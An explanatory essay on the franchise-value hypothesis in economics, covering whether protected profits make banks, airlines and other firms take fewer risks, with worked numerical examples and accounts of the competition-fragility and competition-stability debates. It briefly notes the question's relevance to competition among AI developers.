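# Whether profitable market power makes firms behave more safely

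## What it means for a firm to have profits to protect

The franchise-value hypothesis in economics holds that firms take fewer risks when they expect good profits for years to come, because a disaster would end those profits. The idea comes mainly from research on banks, and economists have looked for the same effect in airlines and other hazardous industries. It also matters for AI policy, because a few very profitable AI developers might be more cautious than many developers in a crowded market.

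Michael Keeley, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, used the hypothesis to explain a puzzle about American deposit insurance, the federal government's promise since the 1930s to repay depositors when a bank fails. In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, Keeley (1990) argued that insurance sold at a fixed rate gives banks an incentive to take excessive risks, yet the system had worked remarkably well for most of its fifty years. In an earlier draft with the same title, Keeley (1988) asked why the serious trouble started only in the early 1980s. His answer was that growing competition had reduced the value of a bank's charter, its licence to do business. With less to lose, banks bought riskier assets and funded less of their business with their owners' money.

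Bank failures rarely reached ten a year between 1940 and 1980, then climbed to a record 280 in 1988, according to *A Costly Evolution*, a chapter in the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's history of the agency. The agency, which insures bank deposits, had yearly losses averaging less than 0.005 percent of insured deposits before 1980 and nearly 0.16 percent from 1980 to 1991. By the end of 1991, its insurance fund had a $7 billion deficit.

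Other conditions changed along with competition. *The Thrift Insurance Crisis* (1989), an FRBSF Weekly Letter published by Keeley's employer, named the steep rise in interest rates from late 1979 through 1981 as the catalyst for the crisis among thrifts, savings institutions that mostly make home loans. For banks, the FDIC's *The Banking Crises of the 1980s and Early 1990s* (2024), written by its researchers in 1997, rejects any single cause. Of the 1,617 banks that failed or needed help between 1980 and 1994, 78 percent were in regions that had gone through a severe downturn, such as the one in Texas when oil prices collapsed. The timing is therefore consistent with Keeley's answer but doesn't prove it.

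### Rent, market power and franchise value

Profitability is how much a firm earns relative to its sales, assets or capital. Some of that profit is the return investors require to keep their money in the business. Rent is profit above what a firm needs to stay in business, and firms usually earn it because rivals cannot easily enter their market or copy them. In the early 1970s the US airline regulator treated 12 percent a year as a reasonable return. By that standard, an airline earning 12 percent was profitable but had no rent to protect.

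Market power is a firm's ability to hold its price above cost without losing most of its customers. Concentration is the extent to which a few firms account for a market's sales. Neither reliably shows whether a firm earns rent, and the airlines are an example. *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?* (Borenstein and Rose, 2014) reports that in 1958, when the government still controlled entry and fares, 23 of the hundred largest routes between American cities were in effect monopolies and another 57 were duopolies. An estimate for 1968 put fares between 20 and nearly 100 percent above the long-run cost of competitive service.

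Yet the airlines earned only ordinary profits. They could not compete on price, so they competed by flying more often, with emptier planes. When the regulator raised fares to restore profits, they added more flights, and their costs rose to match the higher fares. By the early 1970s the average plane flew less than half full. Regulated trucking firms did better under a similar arrangement. For carriers of smaller shipments, rents came to about 15 percent of revenue.

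A firm can also do well among many rivals. In 1980 the United States had 12,735 banks with less than $100 million in assets, and on average they earned about 1.1 percent on those assets, a level that small banks did not reach again until 1993. The FDIC points out that many of them operated in markets that the law still protected, so the national count of banks greatly overstates the competition that any one of them faced. Firms can profit without such protection too. A copper mine with unusually rich ore may sell at the world price alongside hundreds of other mines, with no power over that price, and still earn a rent on every tonne because its costs are lower.

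Franchise value is the present value of the future rents a firm loses if it fails. Banking papers also call it charter value. "Present value" means that a dollar due later counts for less than a dollar today. If a firm expects a rent of $10 million at the end of every year, forever, and discounts the future at 10 percent a year, its franchise value is 10 / 0.10, or $100 million. If it expects rivals to wipe out the rent after three years, the sum is

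10/1.1 + 10/1.1² + 10/1.1³ ≈ $25 million.

Both firms earn the same profit this year, but the second has a quarter as much to protect. Cash and buildings do not count towards franchise value, because creditors can still sell them after a firm fails.

Researchers can't observe franchise value directly, so they infer it, often from what investors will pay for a firm. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, the market value of the capital of the 25 largest US bank holding companies (companies that own banks) fell below the value recorded in their accounts. The FDIC takes this as a sign that investors thought large banks' franchises were losing value.

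### Why a bank's owners might want to gamble

Under limited liability, the owners of a company can lose only the money they put in. If the company owes more than it has, its lenders bear the rest of the loss. Lenders normally protect themselves by charging risky borrowers more or refusing to lend. A bank's main lenders are its depositors, and deposit insurance removes most of their reason to watch what the bank does, because someone with $30,000 in an insured account gets it back whatever the bank did with it.

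Ignoring interest, suppose a bank's owners put in $5 million and insured depositors put in $95 million. The bank can keep the $100 million in something perfectly safe, or it can make a loan that is equally likely to turn it into $110 million or $80 million. The loan loses $5 million on average, but it is attractive to the owners. If it succeeds, they keep $15 million after repaying depositors. If it fails, they get nothing and the deposit insurer has to cover the $15 million shortfall. The owners therefore end up with $7.5 million on average, instead of the $5 million they would have if the bank kept the money safe.

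Economists call it moral hazard when a firm takes more risk because someone else bears part of the loss. An insurer could discourage this by charging riskier banks more, but the FDIC charged a flat rate until Congress ordered risk-based premiums in 1991.

The temptation shrinks as the owners have more to lose. If they had put in $20 million of the $100 million, the same loan would leave them with an average of $15 million instead of $20 million, so they would turn it down. In *Capital Regulation and Bank Risk-Taking*, Furlong and Keeley (1989) derived the general result that a value-maximising bank has less incentive to hold riskier assets as its capital, the owners' own stake, rises. Franchise value can have a similar effect without anyone putting in more money. If the bank with only $5 million of capital also stood to lose future rents worth more than $5 million, the gamble would no longer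 be worth taking.

### What deregulation changed

Much of the evidence comes from two American industries in which the government first restricted competition and later let it in.

In banking, the states were the first to restrict competition. A state earned fees and taxes from the banks it chartered but no charter fees from banks chartered elsewhere, so legislatures kept those banks out. Many also confined each bank to one city or county, and some banned branches altogether. *Regulation and Deregulation of the US Banking Industry* (Kroszner and Strahan 2014) describes the result as a series of local monopolies, with the state taking part of the rents. In 1933 Congress capped the interest banks could pay on deposits, which limited how far they could bid against each other for savers' money.

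The ceilings stopped protecting banks once savers had somewhere else to go, so some of the rent was lost before Congress changed the law. Money-market mutual funds pool savers' cash, lend it for short periods and pay market rates. They were negligible in the mid-1970s, but by 1981 they held the equivalent of 36 percent of comparable bank deposits, by the FDIC's figures. Congress let banks respond with a 1980 law that phased out the ceilings by March 1986, according to the FDIC's *Banking Legislation and Regulation*.

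Geographic limits fell more slowly and state by state. According to Jayaratne and Strahan's *The Benefits of Branching Deregulation*, only fourteen states in 1975 let a bank open branches anywhere within their borders, and no state let out-of-state holding companies buy its banks. By 1990 all but three states allowed statewide branching, and all but Hawaii allowed outside buyers. The Riegle-Neal Act of 1994 removed most of the remaining limits. Because states acted at different times, researchers can compare those that had lifted the limits with those that had not.

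These reforms are not a clean test because they did more than reduce rents. The 1980 law also raised deposit insurance from $40,000 to $100,000 per account, well above the $60,000 or so that the FDIC's chairman thought inflation would justify, which gave more depositors a reason not to watch their bank. A 1982 law lifted statutory limits on real-estate lending by national banks, which hold federal charters. Branching reform, by contrast, favored safety, because a bank confined to one town depends on that town's economy. The FDIC lists bans on branching among the conditions that went with high failure rates. Kroszner and Strahan conclude that ending the geographic limits made banks less risky, even though it exposed them to more competition.

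From 1938 a federal agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, decided which airlines could fly which interstate routes and what they could charge. It admitted no new national airline in forty years, and an existing airline that wanted to join a rival's route had to show that it would not harm the rival. The board did not regulate flights within California, so critics could compare them with the flights it did regulate. In the mid-1960s the cheapest flight from Boston to Washington cost $24.65, while a California airline charged $11.43 to fly between Los Angeles and San Francisco, a trip only 59 miles shorter, in the same kind of aircraft.

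The board began to approve discount fares in 1976. The Airline Deregulation Act of October 1978 phased out its control of fares and entry by January 1983, and the board was to close by 1985. New airlines appeared quickly. Safety rules stayed in force under a separate body, the Federal Aviation Administration. The episode is attractive as a test because only the economic rules changed.

Airline deregulation is an imperfect test of franchise value in particular. The airlines had already spent most of their potential rents on half-empty planes, so they had less to lose from deregulation than their protected position suggests. The Civil Aeronautics Board had also steered lucrative new routes to airlines in financial trouble, so the old system cushioned failure as well as limiting competition. The fall in fares is also hard to credit to the 1978 Act alone. Borenstein and Rose calculate that inflation-adjusted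 average revenue per passenger-mile fell by 2.1 percent a year in the decade before 1978 and by 2.0 percent a year in the decade after.

### Safe for whom

Researchers who ask whether profits make firms "safe" may be asking about the firm's own survival. A bank is safe in that sense if it is unlikely to become insolvent. Or they may mean the safety of the firm's customers, such as an airline's passengers, or of third parties, such as the residents downwind of a chemical plant.

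A firm's financial failure and the harm it does to others don't always occur together. An airline can go bankrupt without ever having hurt a passenger, a bank can fail without its insured depositors losing any money, and a factory can poison a river for years and stay solvent.

The hypothesis best fits risks to a firm's own survival, because a firm that fails loses its rents. Harm to customers threatens those rents only if customers find out and leave or sue, or if a regulator steps in. The link is weaker still for harm to third parties. They can't take their business elsewhere, so the firm loses rents only to the extent that courts, governments or public anger make it. Most of the bank evidence concerns banks' own survival, but the worry about AI developers is mostly about harm to third parties. A finding about bank insolvency therefore carries over only if an accident that hurts outsiders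 would also cost the developer its future profits.

There are three main views on how competition affects safety. According to the franchise-value hypothesis, secure future rents make a firm careful, so more competition makes it take more risk. When applied to banks, this is called the competition-fragility view. Supporters of the competition-stability view think more competition makes banks safer, for instance because cheaper loans make borrowers less likely to default. Others argue that competition can increase or reduce risk, depending on where a firm's profits come from and who pays when it fails.

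## The case that protected profits make firms careful

A valuable charter gives a bank's owners a reason to avoid the risks that deposit insurance encourages. Marcus (1984), in *Deregulation and bank financial policy*, added the charter's value to the standard account of deposit insurance.

Marcus found that a bank does best by avoiding risk if its charter is valuable enough, and by taking as much risk as it can if its charter is worth little. Moderate risk is less attractive because it endangers the charter and collects only part of what the owners could take from the insurer. Since gambling is more likely to be the better choice when a charter is worth less, Marcus warned in 1984 that easier entry into banking could lead to more insolvencies unless the government did something to offset it.

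Keeley explained the bank failures of the 1980s with the same trade-off. The threat of losing a charter may influence a bank well before it is truly worthless. Furlong and Kwan (2005) note in *Market-to-Book, Charter Value, and Bank Risk-Taking* that supervisors decide whether to close a bank based on the capital in its accounts, which leave out the value of the charter. A bank with a valuable charter thus has a reason to keep its recorded capital comfortably high.

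Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan (1996), in *Banks with Something to Lose*, illustrate the idea with an imaginary FirstRisk Bank. The bank has little capital and no franchise value to lose, so it lends to a risky technology start-up. By luck, the start-up grows into the leader of its industry and remains a profitable customer. FirstRisk's owners now have a relationship worth protecting, so they probably stop making such risky loans.

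FirstRisk's franchise value comes from knowing its customer, and no law keeps other banks out. Demsetz and colleagues list efficient management as another source of franchise value that can survive open competition. They also argue that franchise value can restrain risk-taking more steadily than capital, because a recession can wipe out capital quickly while a low-cost bank stays profitable in bad years.

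The San Francisco Fed's *Bank Franchise as a Stabilizing Force* (2024) cites an estimate that American banks' ability to pay depositors less than market interest rates was worth about $1.7 trillion in 2023.

### The no-gambling condition

Marcus and Keeley took the value of a bank's charter as given. *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation* (Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz, 2000) presents a model in which competition between banks determines that value.

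Each year the banks in the model bid for insured deposits by offering an interest rate, then put the money into one of two assets. The prudent asset pays a guaranteed return. The gambling asset pays more if it succeeds but less on average. A bank might still choose it because the deposit insurer covers much of the loss if the gamble fails. At the end of the year a regulator inspects every bank and closes any that can't repay its depositors, so the owners can't expect a rescue or a chance to win the money back by staying open.

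A prudent bank earns its profit this year and every year after. A gambling bank earns more on average this year but may not be there next year. It chooses the prudent asset as long as

extra profit from gambling this year ≤ chance of failure × discounted franchise value.

Hellmann and colleagues call this the no-gambling condition. In the notation of Bizzotto's lecture notes *Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz (2000)* (2016), it reads

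π_G − π_P ≤ (1 − θ) δV_P.

Here π_G and π_P are this year's average profits from gambling and from prudence, and θ is the chance that the gamble succeeds. V_P is what a prudent bank will be worth at the start of next year, and δ, a number below 1, converts next year's money into its value today.

Suppose a firm earns a rent of 10 a year and treats a dollar due next year as worth 90 cents today. Its future profits are worth

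10 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 90.

A firm earns 10 a year, and its future profits are worth 90. It can take a gamble that adds 4 to this year's profit but brings a 5 percent chance of ruin. The expected loss is 0.05 × 90 = 4.5, which is more than 4, so the firm refuses. Then new rivals enter and halve its profit to 5 a year. Its future profits are now worth 45 and the expected loss is only 2.25, so it takes the gamble.

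The answer is the same if the firm considers gambling every year instead of once. Before entry, this is worth 14 / (1 − 0.95 × 0.9), or about 97, compared with 100 for always being cautious. After entry, it is worth about 62, compared with 50 for caution.

The firm takes the risk once its profit falls from 10 a year to less than about 8.9, a drop of only 11 percent. A firm that earned 20 a year could lose half its profit and still refuse it. If the hypothesis is right, competition may have no visible effect on risk for a long time and then suddenly increase it.

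Suarez (1994) reaches a similar result in *Closure Rules, Market Power and Risk-Taking in a Dynamic Model*. In that model, a bank under perfect competition earns no rents, so the threat of closure has no effect on it. The bank's value depends on its own choices about risk, and small changes in competition or regulation can add up until a safe bank switches to a risky policy. Suarez suggests that this could explain why solvency problems appeared so suddenly in American banking.

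The condition also depends on how much the firm values future profits. If it valued next year's dollar at 80 cents instead of 90, its future profits of 10 a year would be worth 40, and it would take the gamble even without new rivals. A firm that is likely to fail anyway behaves similarly. If the original firm had a separate 20 percent chance of failing each year, its future profits would be worth only about 26, and a 5 percent chance of losing them would cost it 1.3 on average. Franchise value therefore does little to restrain a firm in serious trouble, though that may be when outsiders most need it to be careful.

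A firm that weighs a gamble only against its own future profits ignores harm to people who can't make it pay. Suppose a gamble adds 5 to the firm's profits but has a 5% chance of ruining it, and ruin would do 200 of damage to those people. A protected firm whose future is worth 90 would still accept the gamble, because its own average loss would be 4.5, even though the average harm to outsiders would be 10.

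### Why Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz wanted to limit deposit rates

Competition enters the model through the interest rate that banks pay depositors. Suppose prudent loans return 10 percent. A gamble returns 14 percent nineteen times in twenty and loses everything the other time, for an average of 8.3 percent. If the bank has no capital of its own and values a dollar next year at 90 cents today, it stays prudent only while it pays depositors less than 2.4 percent.

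At a deposit rate of 2.4 percent, $100 of deposits earns the bank $7.60 a year from prudent loans and an average of $11.02 from the gamble. The extra $3.42 equals the future profits the bank expects to lose by gambling, so it is indifferent between the two. As depositors become more willing to switch banks for a better rate, competition pushes the rate past this limit and towards the 10 percent that prudent loans earn. A more patient bank, which values next year's dollar at 97 cents, could pay up to 7.7 percent and stay prudent.

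The usual remedy for gambling by banks is a capital requirement, a rule that owners must put in a minimum amount of their own money. Hellmann and colleagues agree that a larger stake discourages gambling, but they assume that shareholders want a higher return than prudent loans pay. Under that assumption, a capital requirement lowers the bank's profit in every future year, and so its franchise value.

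Either effect can be larger. In the example above, suppose shareholders must put in $10 for every $100 of deposits. If they require a 12 percent return, the highest deposit rate at which the bank stays prudent rises from 2.4 to about 2.6 percent. If they require 15 percent, it falls to about 2.3 percent, so the rule makes gambling slightly more tempting.

A high enough requirement can still stop banks from gambling, at least if raising more capital doesn't drive up the price of capital too far. Hellmann and colleagues object that the requirement has to be wastefully high because of how banks compete. If the earlier bank that is indifferent at 2.4 percent plans to gamble, every additional $100 of deposits brings it $11.02 this year instead of $7.60. It then has a reason to offer slightly more than 2.4 percent, take deposits from its rivals and gamble with all its deposits. The capital requirement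 has to be strict enough to make even this plan unattractive.

A ceiling on deposit rates blocks the plan directly and leaves prudent banks with a larger margin to protect, so Hellmann and colleagues favored a ceiling alongside capital requirements. In their basic model, some combination of the two always leaves some people better off than capital requirements alone would, and nobody worse off. They drop the claim that nobody is worse off once they let the cost of capital and the return on loans vary, because some borrowers may then lose.

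They acknowledge that ceilings on deposit interest worked poorly in the United States. Banks that could not offer higher interest gave away toasters and opened more branches, which used up part of their protected profits, as regulated airlines had spent theirs on flying half-empty planes. After the oil shock of 1973, the ceiling was below the rate of inflation, so depositors were losing money in real terms and had good reason to leave.

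Hellmann and colleagues propose a ceiling on deposit rates that would not affect most banks. The government could set it at a fixed margin above the yield on Treasury bills, so that it moved with inflation and lay above the rate that prudent banks choose to pay. Only a bank that wanted to grow fast by gambling would reach it. The government would have to choose the margin well, since a ceiling set too high would not restrain those banks either.

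They also consider limiting the number of banks. This would raise franchise value too, but the remaining banks could still outbid each other for deposits and would still be tempted to grow and gamble. Their argument is for protecting a bank's margin, which limiting the number of banks doesn't necessarily do.

These arguments are theoretical and rest on some strong assumptions. One is that banks choose how risky their loans are. Boyd and De Nicoló later disputed this, arguing that borrowers do much of the choosing. Hellmann and colleagues report that their main results hold even without deposit insurance.

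### A price premium as a bond

The same logic applies to a firm that sells hamburgers or washing machines. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked why a seller would keep a promise about quality if no court would enforce it. In their model, buyers can't check quality before they pay, and managers care only about money. Buyers share information perfectly, so a firm that cheats one customer loses all of them.

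The threat of losing customers doesn't keep a firm honest at the ordinary competitive price. At that price, the firm just covers its costs and earns no rent on future sales, so it loses nothing when customers leave and always cheats on quality. Buyers know this and won't pay for a promise of high quality. They believe the promise only if the price is far enough above cost that the firm would lose more in future rents than it could gain by cheating once. Klein and Leffler compare this extra payment to "protection money".

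Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, analyzed how large the premium must be. An earlier version, Shapiro's *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), has a simple formula:

premium = r × (cost of high quality − cost of the lowest quality),

where r is the interest rate over the time between one sale and the next. Say a brake part costs 100 to make well and 60 to make badly, and r is 10 percent. The premium is 0.10 × 40 = 4, so the price must be 104. An honest firm then earns 4 now and 4 in every later period, worth 44 altogether. A dishonest one sells a bad part for 104, earns 44 once and leaves the market. At any lower price, cheating would pay better.

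A premium of 4 is enough only because buyers discover the bad part before their next purchase. If the firm's reputation reflected the quality of what it sold five periods ago, the price would have to be about 124. If buyers noticed a bad part only one time in ten, the price would have to be 140. Shapiro gives safety features as an example of something customers may be unable to judge even after buying the product. A premium large enough to guarantee the taste of a hamburger might be far too small to guarantee the quality of a part that matters once in ten thousand journeys.

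Regulation can reduce the premium needed. If the law banned any brake part that cost less than 80 to make, cheating would save only 20 and a premium of 2 would be enough to deter it. Safety rules and franchise value can therefore work together, because the rules limit what a firm can gain by cutting corners and the premium gives it a reason not to.

The argument doesn't require barriers to entry. A premium attracts new firms, but they can't win customers by undercutting it, because buyers take a low price as a sign of low quality. In Klein and Leffler's model, the new firms instead compete by spending money they can't recover, for example on advertising or an expensive sign with the firm's name on it. Entry stops when this spending uses up the expected gain. Firms then earn only a normal return on their total investment, but each still has future income that it would lose by cheating, even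 in a market with many firms.

Future profits don't keep a firm honest if everyone knows when it will close. The firm would cheat in its last period, because it would have no later sales to protect. Buyers would expect this and pay only for the lowest quality in that period. The firm would then have no reason to be honest in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Future profits still keep the firm honest if customers know it will close someday but can't tell when.

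### Something to lose and money to spend

Apart from any fear of losing future profits, profitable firms might be safer because they can afford precautions more easily than firms that are struggling to pay their bills. Inspections, spare parts and training cost money, and a firm that delays a product to test it further has to cover its wages and debts in the meantime.

Demsetz and colleagues write that after FirstRisk Bank's lucky loan, its owners would have "both the incentive and the ability" to raise the bank's capital. A firm can have one without the other, though many discussions of profit and safety don't distinguish them.

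For the firm in the earlier example, which earns 10 a year, the gamble might be skipping maintenance that costs 4. Because its future is worth 90, the firm wants to do the work. But if it has only 2 in the bank after a bad year and nobody will lend it the rest, it skips the maintenance anyway. After rivals have halved its profit, the same firm may have 5 in cash and be able to pay for the work, but it skips it because a future worth 45 doesn't justify the cost.

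Cash matters for safety only if borrowing is difficult, because otherwise a firm with good prospects could borrow to pay for any precaution worth its cost. Lenders may refuse because they can't tell whether the money will go to maintenance, or because earlier creditors would have first claim on the benefits. Cash also doesn't by itself make owners want safety, and they can just as easily spend it on a risky expansion.

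The two explanations lead to different predictions:

| Situation | If having something to lose makes firms careful | If having money to spend makes firms careful |
|---|---|---|
| A firm short of cash gets a one-off windfall, and its future profits stay the same | Little change | It spends more on safety |
| A firm learns that strong rivals will arrive in three years | It takes more risk now | No change until its income falls |
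| Owners come to expect a rescue that would let them keep the firm | They take more risk | Little change |
| A firm can choose a safer option without paying anything up front | Firms with better prospects choose it more often | Cash makes no difference |
| Lenders cut off credit for a year to a firm with good long-term prospects | Little change | It cuts maintenance and training |

Profitable firms might have fewer accidents because they have more money to spend on safety, or because they have more future profits to lose. A correlation between profits and safety can't separate these explanations, because firms that earn a lot today usually expect to earn a lot tomorrow. The causation could also run the other way, since accidents reduce profits. Windfalls are more informative because they give a firm cash without raising its expected future profits, but only if the owners don't leave the money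 in the firm as capital, since that would also give them more to lose.

Bank lending offers a way to separate the effect of expected profits from the effect of having more cash to spend on safety, because a bank needs no extra cash to turn down a risky borrower. *The Deposit Franchise and the Risk-Taking Channel of Monetary Policy* (Duque Gabriel, Li and Uppal, 2025) examines how banks responded when the Federal Reserve unexpectedly raised interest rates. Expected profits from deposits rise much more at banks that can leave their deposit rates almost unchanged than at banks that have to pass most of the increase on to depositors.

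Duque Gabriel and colleagues used close to 5 million quarterly observations of individual loans between 2015 and 2024 to compare loans that different banks made to the same company in the same quarter. After a surprise increase in interest rates, banks that could hold their deposit rates down cut their risk-taking more than other banks did. This remained true after they accounted for how much capital each bank had. The result would be expected if banks become more careful when they have more future profit to lose. But higher interest rates also raise these banks' current income, so the study doesn't completely isolate the effect of expected profits.

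## The case that competition makes firms safer

By the early 2000s many economists had concluded that competition makes banks riskier. De Nicolo and Boyd (2003), in *Bank Risk-Taking and Competition Revisited*, complained that this work had led regulators to encourage mergers as a cure for unstable banks, even when the mergers reduced competition. Boyd and de Nicoló (2005) published their own theory in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*. They called the evidence "mixed" and argued that earlier models had left out an effect that comes from banks' borrowers and works in the opposite direction.

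### When borrowers choose the risk

In the model of Hellmann and colleagues, a bank chooses between a safe asset and a gamble whose odds are fixed in advance. This fits a bank buying bonds reasonably well, but Boyd, De Nicolò and Al Jalal (2005) point out in *Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* that the odds of a business loan being repaid depend on how the borrower uses the money. The bank can't fully observe that choice, which depends in turn on the terms of the loan.

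A bank with few rivals charges higher interest. The higher rate reduces what the borrower keeps if the project succeeds, but makes no difference if the project fails and the borrower can't repay the loan anyway. This makes a reliable project with a modest return less attractive compared with a gamble.

Suppose a business borrows $100 and can choose between two projects. The safe one always brings in $112. The risky one brings in $114 three times out of four and nothing the fourth time. At an interest rate of 4 percent, the owner keeps $8 from the safe project and an average of $7.50 from the risky one, so the safe project is better. At 8 percent, the owner keeps $4 from the safe project and an average of $4.50 from the risky one, so the owner chooses the risky one. The two projects are equally profitable for the owner at 6 percent.

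A monopoly bank may charge more than 6 percent even if it understands this. Suppose it has no capital, pays insured depositors 2 percent, and all its borrowers succeed or fail together. At 6 percent it is certain to earn $4 per loan. At 8 percent it has a three in four chance of earning $6 per loan and a one in four chance of failing, in which case the deposit insurer bears the loss, so its average profit is $4.50. If 8 percent is the most that borrowers will pay, the bank charges 8 percent. If a second bank enters and competition pushes the rate below 6 percent, the businesses go back to the safe project and neither bank fails.

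Cheaper loans help even borrowers who never change their plans, because a business that owes less is less likely to go bankrupt. Boyd and colleagues don't deny that competition for deposits can tempt banks to gamble. They say that banks in earlier models competed for deposits but not for loans, and that adding competition for loans can reverse the result.

The bank in the example looks only one year ahead. If it valued a dollar next year at 90 cents, charging 6 percent every year would be worth $40 per loan. Charging 8 percent would be worth only about $14, because the bank would probably fail within three years. A monopolist that expected to keep its rents would therefore keep its rate low to protect them, as the no-gambling condition predicts. Boyd and colleagues' models cover a single period, so they leave out this restraint.

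Boyd and colleagues tested the two theories on about 2,500 American banks in 2003 and on banks in 134 non-industrialized countries from 1993 to 2004. In both samples, banks in more concentrated markets earned higher profits and were closer to failure. Their theory predicts this result, while the franchise-value hypothesis predicts the opposite. However, concentration is only a rough guide to how hard banks compete.

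Akins, Li and colleagues (2016) found a similar result for the 2007–2009 financial crisis. In *Bank Competition and Financial Stability*, they compared American banks by how concentrated deposits were in the states where they operated. Before the crisis, banks facing less competition had wider interest margins and riskier assets. They also had more capital, as Keeley would have expected, but were more likely to fail once the crisis came.

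One of their findings fits Boyd and de Nicoló's explanation less well. Where lenders faced less competition, they approved more mortgage applications, and the difference was largest for people borrowing the most relative to their income. This suggests that the banks themselves chose riskier customers, however their interest rates affected the customers' behavior.

### Doubts about cheaper loans and safer borrowers

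Beyhaghi, Fracassi and Weitzner (2026) argue that interest rates can rise with the number of banks in a market, because banks charge more to cover the risk that other banks have already turned an applicant down. According to McCombs School of Business' *More Banks Mean Higher Costs for Borrowers*, one additional bank in a market was associated with 14 percent more lending and a 1.1 basis point higher probability of default, a small increase of roughly one extra default per 10,000 loans.

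Higher loan rates can make borrowers more careful. A business usually borrows less when loans cost more. If it invests in its best opportunities first, a smaller project earns more on each dollar, which gives the owner more to lose by gambling. Dam and Sengupta (2024) show that this can outweigh the direct effect of the higher rate, which is to encourage risk-taking.

Banks may also respond to safer borrowers by changing whom they lend to, as they do in the model in Wagner's *Loan Market Competition and Bank Risk-Taking*. In that model, competition makes each borrower safer, but it also reduces the bank's franchise value, so the bank wants more risk than before. It switches to riskier borrowers, which more than offsets the improvement in safety.

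### Why the effect may be U-shaped

Martinez-Miera and Repullo (2010), in *Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?*, accept that lower interest rates make borrowers safer. But a bank covers its losses on bad loans with the interest it earns on good ones, and competition reduces that interest.

Suppose a bank has made 100 equal loans, has no capital and pays depositors 2 percent. When a borrower defaults, the bank recovers half the loan and no interest. The default rates are invented, but they fall as the interest rate on loans falls, as Boyd and de Nicoló's argument requires.

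| Banks in the market | Loan rate | Defaults in a normal year | Most defaults the bank can survive | Multiple of normal defaults it can survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 6 | 13.3 | 2.2 |
| A few | 6% | 2 | 7.1 | 3.6 |
| Many | 3% | 1 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

Having many banks in a market makes borrowers safest, but it doesn't make the banks safest. If a recession tripled defaults, the monopolist and every bank in the crowded market would fail, while the banks with a few competitors would survive.

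In Martinez-Miera and Repullo's model, the risk of bank failure usually falls and then rises as the number of banks grows. Once there are enough banks, further entry always makes failure more likely because the lost interest income outweighs the improvement in borrowers' behavior. Adding a second bank to a one-bank town may therefore make banking safer, even if adding a twentieth to a city makes it riskier.

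The result depends on how closely borrowers' defaults are correlated. Boyd and de Nicoló assume that all borrowers succeed or fail together. In a bad year the bank then has no good loans to cover losses on the bad ones, however wide its interest margin. It therefore fails exactly as often as its borrowers do, and competition can only make it safer.

If defaults were independent, a bank with thousands of loans would lose almost the same share of them every year. It could set its interest rate to cover those losses and would hardly ever fail. When defaults are partly correlated, a recession causes many defaults but most borrowers still pay, and the interest they pay can determine whether the bank survives.

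In a large loan portfolio, bad luck affecting single borrowers averages out, leaving only the risk they share. Dam and Sengupta use this to defend the assumption that borrowers fail together. But a shared shock rarely ruins every borrower at once, so the interest margin matters in a large bank too.

The effect of competition on risk may also depend on how efficiently banks screen and monitor borrowers. In De Nicolò and Lucchetta's *Bank Competition and Financial Stability* (2011), perfect competition leads to the lowest feasible bank risk if banks are relatively efficient at this work, or if the work becomes more productive as its scale grows. If neither condition holds, some market power can be better for the economy.

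### Adding banks and joining markets

Most of these models increase competition by adding banks to a market while its savers and borrowers stay the same. American branching reform instead joined local markets that the law had kept apart. Dam and Sengupta (2025), in *Bank Competition and Risk-Taking Under Market Integration*, show that joining markets can have the opposite effect on risk from adding banks to a single market.

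A hypothetical town has two banks, 1,000 savers and 1,000 borrowers. The government lets those banks compete with the single bank in a neighboring town, which has 1,000 savers and 3,000 borrowers. People in the first town can now choose among three banks, which pushes their loan rates down. But the combined market has two borrowers for every saver, up from one in the first town alone, so money to lend is scarcer, which pushes the first town's loan rates up.

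Extra banks push loan rates down, which Dam and Sengupta call the bank-competitor effect. The bank-customer effect comes from the change in the numbers of savers and borrowers, and it can raise or lower loan rates. If the neighboring town had brought many savers and few borrowers, both effects would have lowered loan rates.

A large enough shortage of savings makes the merged market riskier, even though it has more banks, if higher loan rates make borrowers take more risk, and safer if higher rates make them more careful. In the 2020 working paper with the same title, Dam and Sengupta also give examples in which risk falls as the first few markets join and rises as more join.

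One paper concludes that the disagreement among researchers is "an inherent feature of the analysis". For instance, studies of different stages of American deregulation found opposite effects on loan losses, and both can be right under the paper's model. The paper recommends studying each reform separately instead of estimating one average effect.

Dam and Sengupta's model shows that both results could be right, but differences in how researchers measured risk or competition could also explain the conflict. To test the model's explanation, researchers would need to know how many savers and borrowers, as well as banks, each reform brought together.

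### Customers who can leave

The argument about borrowers doesn't carry over to most other industries. An airline's fares, for example, don't change how dangerously its passengers behave. Competition might still make firms in these industries safer, most obviously because customers can leave an unsafe firm only if there is another one to go to.

Hörner's *Reputation and Competition* (2002) starts with why a monopolist has trouble staying careful once it has a good reputation. Suppose a careful bus company gets through 99 months in 100 without a breakdown and a careless one gets through 90. Passengers who at first think their company is equally likely to be either will be almost certain it is careful after a hundred good months in a row. If a bus then breaks down, they are still more than 99.9 percent sure, so they blame bad luck. The company loses hardly any revenue, so it has little reason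 to keep paying for maintenance.

Passengers can leave a company after a single breakdown if a rival has an equally long record without one. They only have to think the company slightly worse than the rival, even if they don't think it careless. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1970 that losing customers can prompt a failing firm to recover. Hörner shows how the threat of losing them can stop a firm from letting its standards slip in the first place.

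This is not an argument for thin profits. As in Klein and Leffler's model, firms stay careful to protect a premium over cost. New firms sell below cost at first, which keeps out firms that would cheat once and disappear. In the simpler version of Hörner's model, the premium eventually settles at

premium = cost of care × interest rate ÷ quality of monitoring.

The quality of monitoring is a careful firm's success rate minus a careless firm's, divided by the careful firm's rate. For the bus company, it is (0.99 − 0.90) / 0.99, or about 0.09. If the interest rate is 1 percent a month, the premium is 11 percent of the monthly cost of care.

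Now suppose a careful company has a serious crash in one month in 10,000, and a careless one in one month in 1,000. To keep firms careful, the premium would have to be about eleven times the cost of care. Customers might refuse to pay that much, and then the threat of losing them would no longer be enough. Competition for customers is therefore better at preventing frequent breakdowns than rare disasters, even when customers notice every accident.

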